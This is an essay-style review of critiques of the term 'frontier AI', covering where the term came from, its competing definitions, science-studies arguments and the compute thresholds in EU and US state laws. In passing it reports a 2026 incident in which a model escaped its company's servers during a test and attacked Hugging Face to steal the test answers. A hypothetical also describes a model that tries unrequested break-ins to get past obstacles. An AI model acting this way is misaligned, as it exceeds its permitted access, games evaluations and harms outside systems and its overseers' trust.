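# Critiques of "frontier AI" and of risk assessment centred on model capabilities

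## The dispute and the ideas it draws on

Since 2023, companies, governments and safety researchers have used "frontier AI" to mean the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, often with the added idea that such models could do severe damage. In October 2023, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, wrote that OpenAI had coined the term and that ministers had let the industry set the agenda. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, asked him for his source. Making Science Public's *Frontier AI* (2023) records the exchange.

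Critics of the term "frontier AI" work mostly in AI ethics and in science and technology studies (STS), which studies how society shapes science and technology and how they shape society. They make three main claims. The first is that industry helped to create the category. The second is that people who assess frontier risk give more weight to a model's abilities than to the setting in which someone uses it. The third is that the category and this way of assessing risk together favour developers' expertise, and so give developers too much say over what counts as safe.

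These claims need different evidence, though people often treat them as one. Dated documents can settle much of the origin claim. Checking the method claim means comparing what testers measured with how harm came about, and checking the power claim means finding out who drafted which rule and who could have refused it. One claim can also hold without the others. OpenAI might have coined the term and still run good tests, or academics might have coined it and companies might still dominate the discussions where officials use it.

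The UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI* (2023) defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that can do a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed today's most advanced models. The definition does not mention who uses the model or for what. This is only weak evidence for the method claim, because an assessment can consider things that a definition leaves out. A definition of "lorry" leaves out roads and drivers, but transport officials still consider them. The method claim depends on whether the assessments that follow also leave out how and by whom the model is used.

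On the eve of the summit, Deborah Raji, a Berkeley researcher who studies algorithmic bias, argued that tech companies should stay out of drafting regulation. She said in The Star's *Cutting-edge AI raises fears about risks to humanity* (2023) that they tend to "underestimate or downplay" the range of harms and resist laws that would cost them money. Her argument is about conflicts of interest, and it leaves open whether anyone outside the companies knows the models well enough to draft regulation without them.

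### Who the critics and the frontier-risk researchers are

Frontier-risk researchers study severe risks from the most capable models, and work in universities, institutes, governments and AI companies. Many come from AI safety, a field that formed in the mid-2010s to work on making AI systems behave as people intend. AI ethics grew out of a longer tradition of studying the social effects of algorithms, and expanded when systems already in use began to cause visible harm. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) trace both histories in *Studying People to Study AI* and ask researchers from both fields what they think of each other's methods.

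Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 people and interviewed 17, across technical, sociotechnical, governance and normative work. Sociotechnical work treats a technology and the people, organisations and rules around it as one system. Respondents of every kind agreed that studies with human subjects yield valuable evidence about AI harms, but the technical researchers tended to value such studies less and worked across disciplines less often. That gives the method claim some support, at least as a description of researchers' habits. But several technical interviewees complained, unprompted by any critic, that their colleagues reduce harm to a single arbitrary score. The survey recruited mainly through one conference that mixes the two communities, so it probably understates how much they differ.

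Some people belong to both groups, or at least sit on the same committees. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and well-known sceptic of catastrophic forecasts, reviewed the UK government's *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023) alongside Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, who both take such forecasts seriously. The reviewers only commented, and the paper carries a notice that it does not represent their views. The chairs and vice-chairs of the safety chapter in the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) include Bengio; Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament who has written against the political power of tech companies; and Markus Anderljung, lead author of a July 2023 paper that gave an early formal definition of frontier AI.

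The agendas have also begun to overlap. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) lists system safety and the assessment of downstream impacts alongside the evaluation of AI systems. System safety is the engineering tradition that treats safety as a property of a whole system in use. Listing a research priority doesn't commit anyone to work on it, but the list does make it harder to claim that frontier-risk researchers are unaware of the objection.

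Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) point out in *What Is AI Safety?* that the boundaries between fields affect which researchers politicians treat as experts and invite into public debate. They argue that AI safety should cover any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI, including research on biased hiring software, and that many people in the field would accept this definition if asked but do not act on it. The STS critics also start from how things are classified and what follows from the classification.

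### Ideas from science and technology studies

Bowker and Star (1999), in *Sorting Things Out*, describe a classification system as a set of boxes into which people put things to get some work done. They argue that every category promotes one point of view and silences another. One of their cases is a list of 336 "nursing interventions" that researchers at the University of Iowa drew up in the early 1990s. Until then, one nurse said, hospitals had billed for nursing as part of the room: "we were just thrown in with the cost of the room." The list made nurses' work visible, so that they could study it and argue that it should be paid for. It also gave managers a way to watch nurses more closely, and perhaps to hand some of their tasks to cheaper staff. Some work fitted the list badly, such as joking with a frightened patient, which is useful but hard to define as an intervention with a clear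 start and end.

Critics read "frontier AI" in the same way. The category draws attention to large general-purpose models and the catastrophes they might cause, and it leaves out a cheap scoring program in a benefits office. But Bowker and Star are more careful than some who borrow from them. They call the silencing inescapable and describe each category as an ethical choice that is "not bad, but dangerous". Any category the critics put in place of frontier AI will therefore silence something too. Categories are worth arguing about early because they are hard to change once bureaucracies have built on them.

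In *States of Knowledge* (2004), Sheila Jasanoff proposes that people's ways of knowing the world and their ways of organising life in it come into being together, which she calls co-production. Charis Thompson's chapter in the same book discusses the African elephant, which international bodies once treated simply as endangered. Over successive rounds of negotiation, African states argued that people could both hunt and protect elephants, and the animal's status moved from "endangered" to "manageable". Thompson argues that the new status emerged along with a shared African political position that could support managing herds across many sites, and that elephant biology alone did not settle it.

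In the case of AI, co-production would mean that governments set up institutes to test frontier models, and the institutes' tests then give "frontier" much of its meaning in practice. This is plausible and also hard to refute. Jasanoff offers co-production as an idiom for interpreting events and denies that it is a theory with predictive power. She rejects both the view that science simply mirrors nature and the view that it merely reflects social and political interests, so critics who conclude that frontier risk is only a corporate story are leaving out half of her idea.

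A related concept is the sociotechnical imaginary, a widely shared and institutionally backed picture of the future that a technology should bring or must avoid. *Containing the Atom* (Jasanoff and Kim, 2009) introduced it by comparing nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. American officials presented the state as the responsible regulator of a potentially runaway technology that needed containment. In South Korea the dominant picture was "atoms for development". Although the physics was the same in both countries, they later responded very differently to the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl and to the spread of the anti-nuclear movement.

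An imaginary is easy to find in the official language of 2023. The European University Institute's *Frontier AI, power and the public interest* describes policymakers who placed humanity at a crossroads between exponential benefit and irreparable harm, and calls the rhetoric inflationary. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) looked for imaginaries in one text each from an organisation that warns of extinction, an investor who wants AI development to speed up, and a research institute critical of the industry. They found a vision of the future in all three, including the critics' text, and warned that some critical scholarship creates its own fatalism by treating AI's harms as too deeply rooted for governance to address. Three texts can show how such visions differ, but they are weak evidence that any of these visions influenced a law.

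The last idea is a programme for action. Stilgoe, with Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten, set out a framework for responsible innovation in 2013 that asks four things of people developing a technology:

- anticipation: work out what the technology might do, including what nobody intends;
- inclusion: bring in the people it would affect;
- reflexivity: examine one's own assumptions and interests;
- responsiveness: change course in the light of all this.

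Their test case was SPICE, a British geoengineering project. Its team planned to test equipment for spreading sunlight-reflecting particles in the stratosphere by spraying water from a balloon at the top of a one-kilometre hose. The spray was harmless, so an assessment of physical danger alone would have allowed the trial. But the research council that funded the project delayed the trial so the team could do more work on possible later uses and on what the public thought. The team called it off in 2012, amid concern over a related patent application and the lack of rules for such experiments.

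Scholars of responsible innovation do not treat these four parts as settled. Fisher, Smolka and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible innovation scholarship*, reviewed some 300 articles from the field's main journal and listed the framework among more than sixty related concepts and approaches, some of them rivals. The framework also gives mixed results when applied to frontier AI. Frontier-risk researchers spend much of their time on anticipation, arguably more than most technologists ever have. The critics' complaint is mainly about inclusion, meaning who does the anticipating and whose futures are considered.

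None of these ideas shows that a category is false or useless just because people made it. Bowker and Star's history of death statistics describes how, by 1930, the officials who maintained the international list of causes of death recorded an adult's starvation as a misfortune and a child's as homicide. A committee made that distinction, and it carries an obvious moral judgement, but the adults and children had all starved. A health service that refused to use any list would have no way to notice an epidemic. Knowing who created a category, and for whom, does not establish whether it picks out something real or whether it helps.

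### Capability, context and risk

The method claim depends on several terms that are often used loosely. A model's capability is what it can do when someone prompts, equips and tests it well. Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe it, crudely by their own account, as a performance ceiling. Propensity is what the model tends to do. The EU's Code of Practice separates the two. *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP, gives offensive hacking skill as an example of a capability, and unreliability and discriminatory bias as examples of propensities. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the Code also counts "affordances" as a source of risk, roughly what the surrounding set-up allows a model to do. Affordances are part of the deployment context, which is the users, tools, permissions, organisation and defences that surround a model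 in use.

A hazard is something that could lead to harm, and harm is damage that has happened. OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* draws the same line when it separates AI hazards from AI incidents. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. For a harm that can recur, a rough formula is

expected harm per year = N × p × q × S

where N is the number of times people use the model, p is the chance that a use produces a hazardous act, q is the chance that the act gets through to cause damage, and S is the size of the damage. Where the act takes skill, capability puts a cap on p: a model that cannot break into a computer will not do so, however anyone asks. Propensity and the user's intentions decide where p falls below the cap. Most of N, q and S comes from the context.

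In a hypothetical example, a model can break into computers running out-of-date software, and once in every 1,000 tasks it tries to do so without being asked, to get round an obstacle. One customer, a security firm, runs the model on a sealed network of dummy machines. The other customer sells it to the public as an office assistant with full internet access.

| | Security firm | Office assistant |
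|---|---|---|
| Break-in capability | same | same |
| Unrequested attempts per task | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Tasks per year (N) | 10,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Attempts per year (N × p) | 10 | 10,000 |
| Attempts that break into an outside machine (q) | none | 1 in 100 |
| Break-ins per year | 0 | 100 |

A test of the model's hacking ability gives the same score for both customers, and so does a measurement of its propensity. The office assistant produces 10,000 hazardous acts a year, of which 100 end in a break-in. The damage depends on whether the machine held holiday photos or a hospital's drug records. If the hospital patches its software, the risk falls even though the model has not changed.

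Frontier-risk researchers can answer that replacing the model with one that cannot break into anything also reduces the right-hand column to zero, without anybody having to find and fix every neglected server. A developer can also measure capability before release, when N and q are guesses, and it permanently loses control of the context if it publishes the model's weights. The ceiling is therefore a sensible place to start for harms that need rare skill.

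The argument does not apply to harms caused by a lack of skill. If hospital staff trust a model to read drug charts, a less capable model is more dangerous because it misreads more of them, and no limit on dangerous abilities will address that risk.

The factors also overlap. To find the most a model can do, testers have to give it tools, because the same weights can do more with a code interpreter and a web browser than in a chat window alone. Every capability test therefore includes some context, namely the tools and time the testers allowed.

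## Where the term "frontier AI" came from and what it implies

The claim that industry created the category is the easiest of the three to check, because a new term should leave dated records of its early use. Brigitte Nerlich, who studies the language of science, looked for such records in October 2023 after reading Stilgoe's statement that OpenAI had coined "frontier AI", and published the results on the blog Making Science Public.

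### The phrase before 2023

Nerlich first looked in the Oxford English Dictionary, which had no entry for "frontier AI" but did have one for "frontier" as an adjective meaning at the cutting edge of research. One of its two examples, from 1955, is about guided missiles. The other, from 2018, lists artificial intelligence among "frontier technologies", along with blockchain and biometrics. English speakers could have said "frontier AI" at any time, much as they talk about frontier physics, without meaning a particular kind of model.

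She then searched Nexis, a database of news articles, for "frontier AI" and "frontier artificial intelligence". Hundreds of the hits were irrelevant, because journalists have long called AI the next, last or final frontier. She skimmed the results from 2006 onwards and found the phrase itself appearing around 2018, quite often in Chinese news sources. In March of that year, China Daily reported that Wan Gang, China's science minister, had promised to train people for "key and frontier AI-related science issues". A month later, CIO Magazine wrote that China led the way on "frontier AI research such as deep learning". Translation may explain some of this, since *qianyan*, a common Chinese word for the cutting edge of research, often becomes "frontier" in English.

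Her search of Scopus, an index of academic articles, returned nine results for the short form of the phrase and three for the long one. The earliest result in each set is a 2019 article by Chinese authors, one on the ethics of AI in medicine and the other on finance.

None of these writers meant what the British government meant in 2023. In the minister's sentence, "frontier" probably modifies "issues", not "AI". The finance paper counts expert systems, which were most popular in the 1980s, among its frontier technologies. The two words already appeared together in 2018, but nobody in Nerlich's examples used them to name a class of models. Schneier on Security's *How the “Frontier” Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (2024), an essay by Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier, nevertheless says that people were calling powerful foundation models "frontier AI" as early as 2018. Researchers only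 began using the term "foundation models" in 2021, for models trained on broad data that can be adapted to many tasks.

Nerlich's search also skips from 2019 to 2023, and she says that she is leaving out a lot. In those years, companies began to sell access to large language models and safety researchers began to write policy proposals about them. Nexis and Scopus miss most internal documents, company blogs and preprints. Someone at OpenAI may well have been the first to use "frontier AI" in its present sense, but nobody in the exchange produced the document. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had asked for it, said he understood that the phrase was in use before the earliest proper definition he could find.

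Stilgoe's criticism of the summit does not depend on who coined "frontier AI". He had made it a few months earlier without using the term (Stilgoe, 2023). He compared AI with genetic engineering, whose leading scientists met at Asilomar in California in 1975 and agreed guidelines for their own work. Senator Ted Kennedy objected at the time that they were making public policy, and "they were making it in private". Stilgoe's complaint was likewise about who sets the agenda, and he wanted the summit to hear from people likely to use AI and people whose livelihoods it might disrupt.

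### Five definitions in six months

The definition that Ó hÉigeartaigh had found came from *Frontier AI Regulation*, which Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) posted on 6 July. In May, Toby Shevlane and colleagues had already used "frontier" for models that were close to or above the average ability of the most capable existing models, and that differed from other models in scale, design or some similar respect. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023, since revised) quotes this wording alongside later definitions.

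Ó hÉigeartaigh described the July paper as having a few OpenAI co-authors "but predominantly others". The author list supports this. Of the 24 authors, four list OpenAI as an affiliation, two Google DeepMind, one Microsoft and one Cohere For AI, the research arm of the company Cohere. Another worked on the paper while a contractor for OpenAI. The rest came from universities, think tanks and a law firm. Developers had a larger share of the lead authors, three of whom, out of six, worked for OpenAI or Google DeepMind. These counts don't establish who shaped the text, because people could be listed as authors for giving detailed feedback or taking part in a workshop on the draft. Being listed also did not mean that they endorsed every claim.

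Anderljung and colleagues introduced the category as "what we term" frontier AI, defining the term for their own purposes. They applied it to highly capable foundation models that "could possess dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to ...". Their examples of such capabilities included helping a non-expert make a biological weapon and evading human control.

The definition says "could" because they wanted the category to cover models that might turn out to be dangerous. Many of the precautions they proposed, such as assessing a model before release, have to happen before anyone knows whether it is. They thought the models on the market in July 2023 did not yet appear to have dangerous capabilities, so the category may have been empty when they defined it. They advised regulators to assume that the next generation might belong in it.

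The term "frontier AI" is also narrower than "dangerous AI". Anderljung and colleagues excluded systems that do only one kind of thing, even dangerous ones, such as a drug-discovery system that proposed more than 40,000 candidate molecules when researchers set it to look for poisons. They suggested more targeted regulation for these systems. They also admitted that their definition of frontier AI was too imprecise for use in regulation.

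On 26 July OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that works on the safety of frontier models. They described these as models that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". Read literally, this excludes every existing model. The Forum now uses a more workable rule for membership, which defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, either on ordinary benchmarks or on tests of high-risk abilities. If the best model already in wide use a year ago scores 70 on a benchmark, a company whose model scores 71 today can qualify, even if the current leader scores 95. The Forum deliberately made the rule broad so that more organisations could contribute to its work.

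The British government had announced £100 million in April for a Foundation Model Taskforce, and by September had renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce. Announcing the change, the government said the new term covered highly capable foundation models with potential dangers "sufficient to severely threaten public safety and global security". Anderljung, Jonas Schuett and Robert Trager had used the same words on 10 July, in a blog post for the Centre for the Governance of AI. This match is the clearest sign in Nerlich's trace of how a definition reached a government, and it points to a research centre. None of the three listed an AI company affiliation in the July paper. The match doesn't show who brought the words into government, and the Taskforce was recruiting technical experts at the time.

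In October, the UK government dropped danger from its definition of frontier AI. Its discussion paper for the summit defined the term only by the breadth of a model's abilities and its relative performance, and gave the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard as current examples. The paper left out AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, because AlphaFold cannot do a wide variety of tasks.

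| Date in 2023 | Who | What makes a model "frontier" | Is possible danger part of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Shevlane and colleagues | Near or above the average of the most capable models, and different from others | No |
| 6 July | Anderljung and colleagues | High capability and possible severe danger | Yes |
| 26 July | Founders of the Frontier Model Forum | More capable than the most advanced existing models | No |
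| September | Frontier AI Taskforce | High capability and possible severe danger | Yes |
| October | UK government, for the summit | As capable as today's most advanced models, or more so | No |

Definitions of "frontier AI" that refer to danger can cover different models from those that do not. A model that leads every benchmark this year but could not help anyone do serious damage is a frontier model by the summit's definition but not by Anderljung's. If somebody three years later gives away a model that is well behind the leaders but good enough to help an amateur shut down a hospital's computers, it would meet Anderljung's definition and not the summit's.

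The two definitions also give different meanings to the claim that frontier AI is dangerous. If the definition includes possible danger, the claim is almost true by definition, but such models may not exist. If the definition includes only relative performance, there is always a frontier model, but someone has to find out whether it is dangerous. Anyone who switches between the definitions could conclude that dangerous models exist without any evidence that they do. The British government used both definitions within two months, which made this mistake easy, though that doesn't prove that any official made it.

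Three years later, there is still no agreed definition. Ravindran, Venkataraghavan and colleagues (2026), in *A Frugal AI Framework for India*, found that some writers define frontier AI by relative capability, some define it by capability plus risk, governments use the amount of computing that goes into training, and others mix these. The commitments that companies made at the Seoul summit in 2024 kept the relative definition but extended it from models to "models or systems". *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) extends it further to agents, groups of agents and robots built on the leading models, and lets the boundary move with a system's tools, permissions and operating environment. The category then includes part of the deployment context, so nobody can tell from the model alone whether it belongs.

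### Coining, defining and establishing

People who say industry made the term could mean that a company coined it, that companies defined it, or that they got others to use it, and the evidence is different for each.

There is evidence that someone put the words "frontier AI" together before OpenAI did, but no record of who first used them in the current sense. The term may not have a single originator, because it combines two ordinary words and several people could have arrived at it independently.

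Company staff helped to define the term, but it is too strong to say that industry defined it. Shevlane worked at Google DeepMind, and half of the July paper's lead authors worked for developers. Most of its 24 authors did not, however, and three researchers at a governance centre had published the wording that the Taskforce adopted.

The evidence for industry's role is strongest when it comes to establishing the term. OpenAI published the July paper on its website, and within three weeks four of the leading developers had used "frontier" in the name of their joint body. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* lists documents from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic that use the term. Judging by Nerlich's nine articles, academic journals contributed almost nothing.

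Governments also did a great deal to spread the term. The White House used it in its July 2023 document on the companies' voluntary commitments. The British government used it in the name of a taskforce and then put it on the agenda of an international summit. On the eve of that summit, an Associated Press story in The Star called it "the latest buzzword". British ministers had other terms to choose from, since the taskforce's name had already used "foundation model" and drafts of the EU's AI Act used "general purpose AI". Without the summit, "frontier AI" might have remained the jargon of a few companies and the researchers around them.

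### Objections to the word

In *The harms of terminology* (*AI and Ethics*, 2024), Gina Helfrich argues that people should reject "so-called 'frontier AI'" because the term itself does harm. Other critics object to the term as hype or for its associations with colonial conquest.

Ravindran and colleagues summarise the objection that frontier AI is hype. On this view, frontier AI is hypothetical, and talking about it draws attention away from the harms AI is doing now and towards existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival. If frontier AI is defined by relative performance, the charge that it is hypothetical is wrong, since millions of people were using ChatGPT when the government named the model behind it as an example. If the definition includes danger, the charge was reasonable in July 2023, because Anderljung and colleagues themselves doubted that any deployed model qualified.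 It became less reasonable after a real, though not catastrophic, incident in July 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of the company's secure servers during an internal test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test.

Sanders and Schneier make the colonial argument at length. They start with the historian Frederick Jackson Turner, who argued in 1893 that the settlement of the West explained the American character. Later historians, including Patricia Nelson Limerick, argued that white settlers had used the idea of an open frontier to justify subjugating the people already living there. Sanders and Schneier call an idea used this way a "permission structure", and they think AI companies have found one too.

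The essay's best parallel is with the California gold rush. Miners in the 1840s trespassed on public land yet staked private claims to its minerals and even its water. AI companies have likewise trained models on copyrighted work on untested legal grounds, hoping, according to the essay, that the law can't keep up. The essay also points to the Kenyan workers whom OpenAI paid little more than a dollar an hour to process training data that included descriptions of murder and child abuse. It warns that Americans who think of themselves as a frontier people may exempt their own country from rules they expect China to follow.

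The comparison fits much of the industry's conduct, but it doesn't show that the word helped cause that conduct. Companies took the text and hired the cheap labour before "frontier AI" caught on, and would presumably have done the same in pursuit of "advanced AI". Sanders and Schneier also discuss a looser idea, AI as humanity's next frontier, which investors and politicians use to sell growth. *AI for Not Bad* makes a similar complaint from within the field, objecting to talk of the "AI frontier" as something beneficent. Anderljung and colleagues used the word to identify models they wanted regulators to watch, which is hard to read as a call to seize land.

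Stephanie Wakefield, a geographer at Florida Atlantic University, makes the opposite complaint in *Frontier Panic* (2026). She views frontiers favourably, and says "frontier model" simply meant a cutting-edge system until around 2023, when labs, governments and safety researchers made it the name of a hazard that only labs and safety organisations could manage.

Wakefield thinks the same thing happened earlier with the climate. Johan Rockström, who proposed a set of planetary boundaries that humanity should not cross, compared our position to that of a man at the edge of Victoria Falls, who should stay behind the fence upstream. Wakefield answers that people travel from all over the world to stand at that edge. She wants amateurs to be free to train, modify and break models, and fears that guardrails will prevent new kinds of art and technology from appearing. She too relies on Turner, but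 for his picture of a wilderness that transformed the people who entered it. She mentions the conflict with American Indian nations, but it does little to lessen her enthusiasm.

Wakefield is right that the meaning of "frontier AI" shifted in 2023, and Nerlich noticed the shift at the time. But Wakefield overstates how far the meaning shifted. She quotes the Frontier Model Forum's 12-month rule and concludes that a frontier model must be dangerous as well as strategically important, but a harmless model could meet that rule on ordinary benchmarks. She also likens the industry's warnings about rogue models to climate scenarios that had not come true, although her essay opens with the attack on Hugging Face. She does accept that some of the risks are real.

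Sanders and Schneier read "frontier" as permission for companies to go ahead, while Wakefield reads it as a warning to everyone else to keep out. Nerlich had suggested an explanation before either essay appeared. In AI, she wrote, the word can mean pioneering or point to existential danger, like the drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit. She thought this ambiguity probably made it good at attracting attention. Sanders and Schneier share Wakefield's worry that a handful of companies will end up in control, but they want stronger market regulation and a publicly provided alternative to corporate AI, while Wakefield wants fewer guardrails and more freely available models. People with such different politics can each find their fears in the word, so it probably does little to shape their politics.

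Ravindran and colleagues, who want India to build cheap systems for particular tasks, claim the word for their own approach. They suggest that the frontier of AI could also be the smallest model that does the job. Their suggestion shows that every standard definition of "frontier" ranks models by how much they can do, a point missing from the arguments over colonialism. Under those definitions, a clinic's small, reliable translation model will never be at the frontier, however hard it was to build.

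### Why researchers keep it

Frontier-risk researchers have mostly treated the choice of word as a practical matter. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum written soon after the Frontier Model Forum's founding, weighs "frontier AI" against five rivals for people who talk to policymakers about catastrophic risk:

- "Advanced AI" is plain and neutral, but speakers have to explain what counts as advanced.
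- "General-purpose AI" sounds less speculative than some of the others, and covers models that are nowhere near the most capable.
- "AGI", artificial general intelligence, strikes many people as science fiction, and some in AI ethics as marketing.
- "Transformative AI" is jargon, and experts disagree about what it means.
- "Superintelligence" is likely to sound weird, and to put off people in AI ethics in particular.

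The post described "frontier AI" as very helpful for talking about the most advanced models at a given moment, but preferred "advanced AI" as a default. It briefly mentioned the word's colonial association, which one person had raised, but countered that "frontier" has a good record in Washington, at least among Democrats, from John F. Kennedy's "New Frontier" to the proposed Endless Frontier Act. It also warned that people who use the term might seem more sympathetic to industry, since industry had settled on it.

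Some of this advice is about accuracy, though a critic could fairly say that it is about what will appeal to an audience. The author points out that models behind the frontier can also be dangerous and will be available to more people, so governance should cover them too. One expert who commented on a draft was wary of any term that suggests a single threshold beyond which the risk becomes catastrophic.

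*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* deals with the criticism more briefly. It notes in one sentence that the term has been criticised, cites Helfrich, and goes on using it. The implied defence is that governments and companies already use the term, so readers will know what it refers to. That is a decent reason to use it in a paper about auditing, but it doesn't answer the objection that the common usage is the problem.

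A better reply is that the category would remain without the name. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* mentions two other labels that a law might use, "dual-use foundation models" and "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". European law uses the second and regulates much the same models from much the same companies. If everyone took Helfrich's advice, developers would still test those models for the same dangerous abilities under another name. Critics who object to the testing would therefore gain very little, though researchers would also lose very little by giving up a word that some of their readers find offensive.

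### Whether names change policy

Much of this dispute assumes that what people call a technology affects what governments do about it. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review covering 101 definitions of 69 terms, argues that this assumption is correct and collects some evidence for it.

The most concrete evidence that the choice of words has consequences comes from law. The Outer Space Treaty of the 1960s was meant to keep weapons of mass destruction out of space, and it banned states from placing them "in orbit". The Soviet Union then developed a system that could send nuclear weapons through space without, strictly speaking, putting them in orbit. In the 1990s, American export controls defined a "high-performance computer" by a fixed speed, and officials had to revise the figure six times in a decade as ordinary machines caught up. In both cases the words mattered because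 they set the scope of a rule. Nobody was misled by the connotations of "orbit", and a legislature that writes its own definition of "frontier model" can set whatever scope it wants. The connotations matter more where a law leaves the term undefined, because courts in many countries then fall back on its ordinary meaning.

There is less evidence about how a term shapes the way officials think. The review cites research by Krafft and colleagues, who found that policymakers tend to define AI by comparison with human performance, while AI researchers more often define it by what the technology does. Krafft and colleagues suggest that this may incline policymakers towards future threats, but policymakers who already worry about future threats might also prefer that kind of definition. The experiments in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and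 Gilardi, 2025) found that people who had read headlines about catastrophe were still more worried about immediate risks. However, they tested whole stories on members of the public, not single terms on officials.

In the British case, however, the government's account suggests that the focus came before the name. When it renamed its Taskforce in September 2023, the government explained that the new name reflected the team's focus on frontier AI. The name may still have made that focus harder to change, as Bowker and Star would expect of a category that a bureaucracy has come to rely on.

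Researchers can't separate the effect of a name from the reasons people chose it by looking at a single renaming. They could test the effect more cleanly by giving officials the same description of a model, labelled "frontier AI" for some and "general-purpose AI" for others, and asking what rules should apply to the model.

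## How laws decide which models count as frontier

Legislators need a more precise definition of frontier models than researchers do, because a company needs to know whether a law applies to it, preferably before it spends heavily on training a model, and a regulator may have to prove in court that it does. People have tried to identify frontier models by how they compare with their rivals, what they can do in tests, how much computing went into them, how large their developer is, and how widely or where customers use them. Most laws combine at least two of these criteria.

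### Ways of drawing the line

Defining frontier models by relative performance is closest to the ordinary meaning of "frontier". The Frontier Model Forum's 12-month rule is based on relative performance. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, similarly count general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks.

They admit that defining the frontier by a time lag gives odd results when the pace of progress changes. Suppose the best system scored 60 a year ago and scores 90 today. Anything above 60 then counts as frontier, which could be dozens of systems. If the best score had only risen from 88 to 90, almost no system except the leader would count. A developer also can't know in advance whether its model will qualify, because that depends on what its competitors release in the meantime.

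Testing for dangerous abilities is more direct. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, covered models that performed well at tasks posing a serious security risk, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. But someone has to judge what counts as performing well, and a model can't be tested before it exists.

Developers can estimate training compute before they start, and models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out that compute is therefore a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. In the earlier formula for expected harm, compute is a rough guide to the cap on p, the chance that a use produces a hazardous act. It doesn't measure how many people use the model, what defences they have or how much damage an act would do.

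Legislators use a developer's size mostly to exempt small companies, and which models a law covers depends heavily on how it combines this test with the others. SB 1047, California's first attempt at a frontier law, went through several versions before the governor vetoed it in 2024. An early version covered models that were either trained with more than 10^26 operations or likely to perform as well as a 2024 model of that size, so it would have covered more small models as methods improved. The final version required a model both to pass a compute threshold and to have cost more than $100 million to train, so it would have exempted more large models as computing got cheaper.

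Few legal definitions use deployment context to pick out models. Among non-legal sources, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) goes furthest, with a boundary that depends on a system's tools and permissions. It also rejects fixed compute thresholds and includes models that lead only in a specialised field. This definition suits a survey of risks, but a company would struggle to comply with a law based on it, because giving a model a new tool could immediately make it count as frontier.

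### The lines now in force

The EU AI Act's category is the "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model falls into this category if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, or if the European Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. Developers then have two weeks to notify the Commission, according to *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026).

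When the Commission designates a model, it considers how many people use it. Under the relevant annex, as adopted in 2024, a model is presumed to have a high market impact once it has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. In principle, the Commission could therefore regulate a cheap model because so many people depend on it, but this doesn't seem to be a priority. In an internal note from early 2026, summarised in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), the Commission put a review of the compute threshold on its list for the year and moved work on the systemic-risk criteria down that list.

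California's law, SB 53, uses training compute alone to decide which foundation models are "frontier". Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers any foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, including the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year is a "large frontier developer" and has many more duties.

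New York's law originally differed from California's in having a $100 million cost floor and covering distilled models, which developers train to imitate larger ones. Amendments in March 2026 removed both, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now has California's definitions almost word for word. Illinois became the third state with such a law in July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* identifies a yearly independent audit of large developers as the main novelty.

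Congress has not enacted a definition. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft in the House, would adopt the states' figure, according to *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, a comment from the Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank.

| | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (operations) | Over 10^25 | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 |
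| Revenue test | None | $500 million for most duties | $500 million for most duties | $500 million for most duties |
| Way in for a model under the line | Capability, or a Commission decision | None | None | None |
| Way out for a model over the line | Developer shows it is less capable than the leaders | None | None | None |
| Start | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with safety frameworks and audits from 2028 |

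The think tank says there is no strong technical basis for these numbers, and the history of 10^26 supports this. The number first appeared in Biden's order, as a placeholder until the Department of Commerce could work out something better. No model on the market had reached it at the time. The order is no longer in force, but three states have since written the same number into law.

### A worked example

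A common approximation for the training compute of a language model is

C = 6ND

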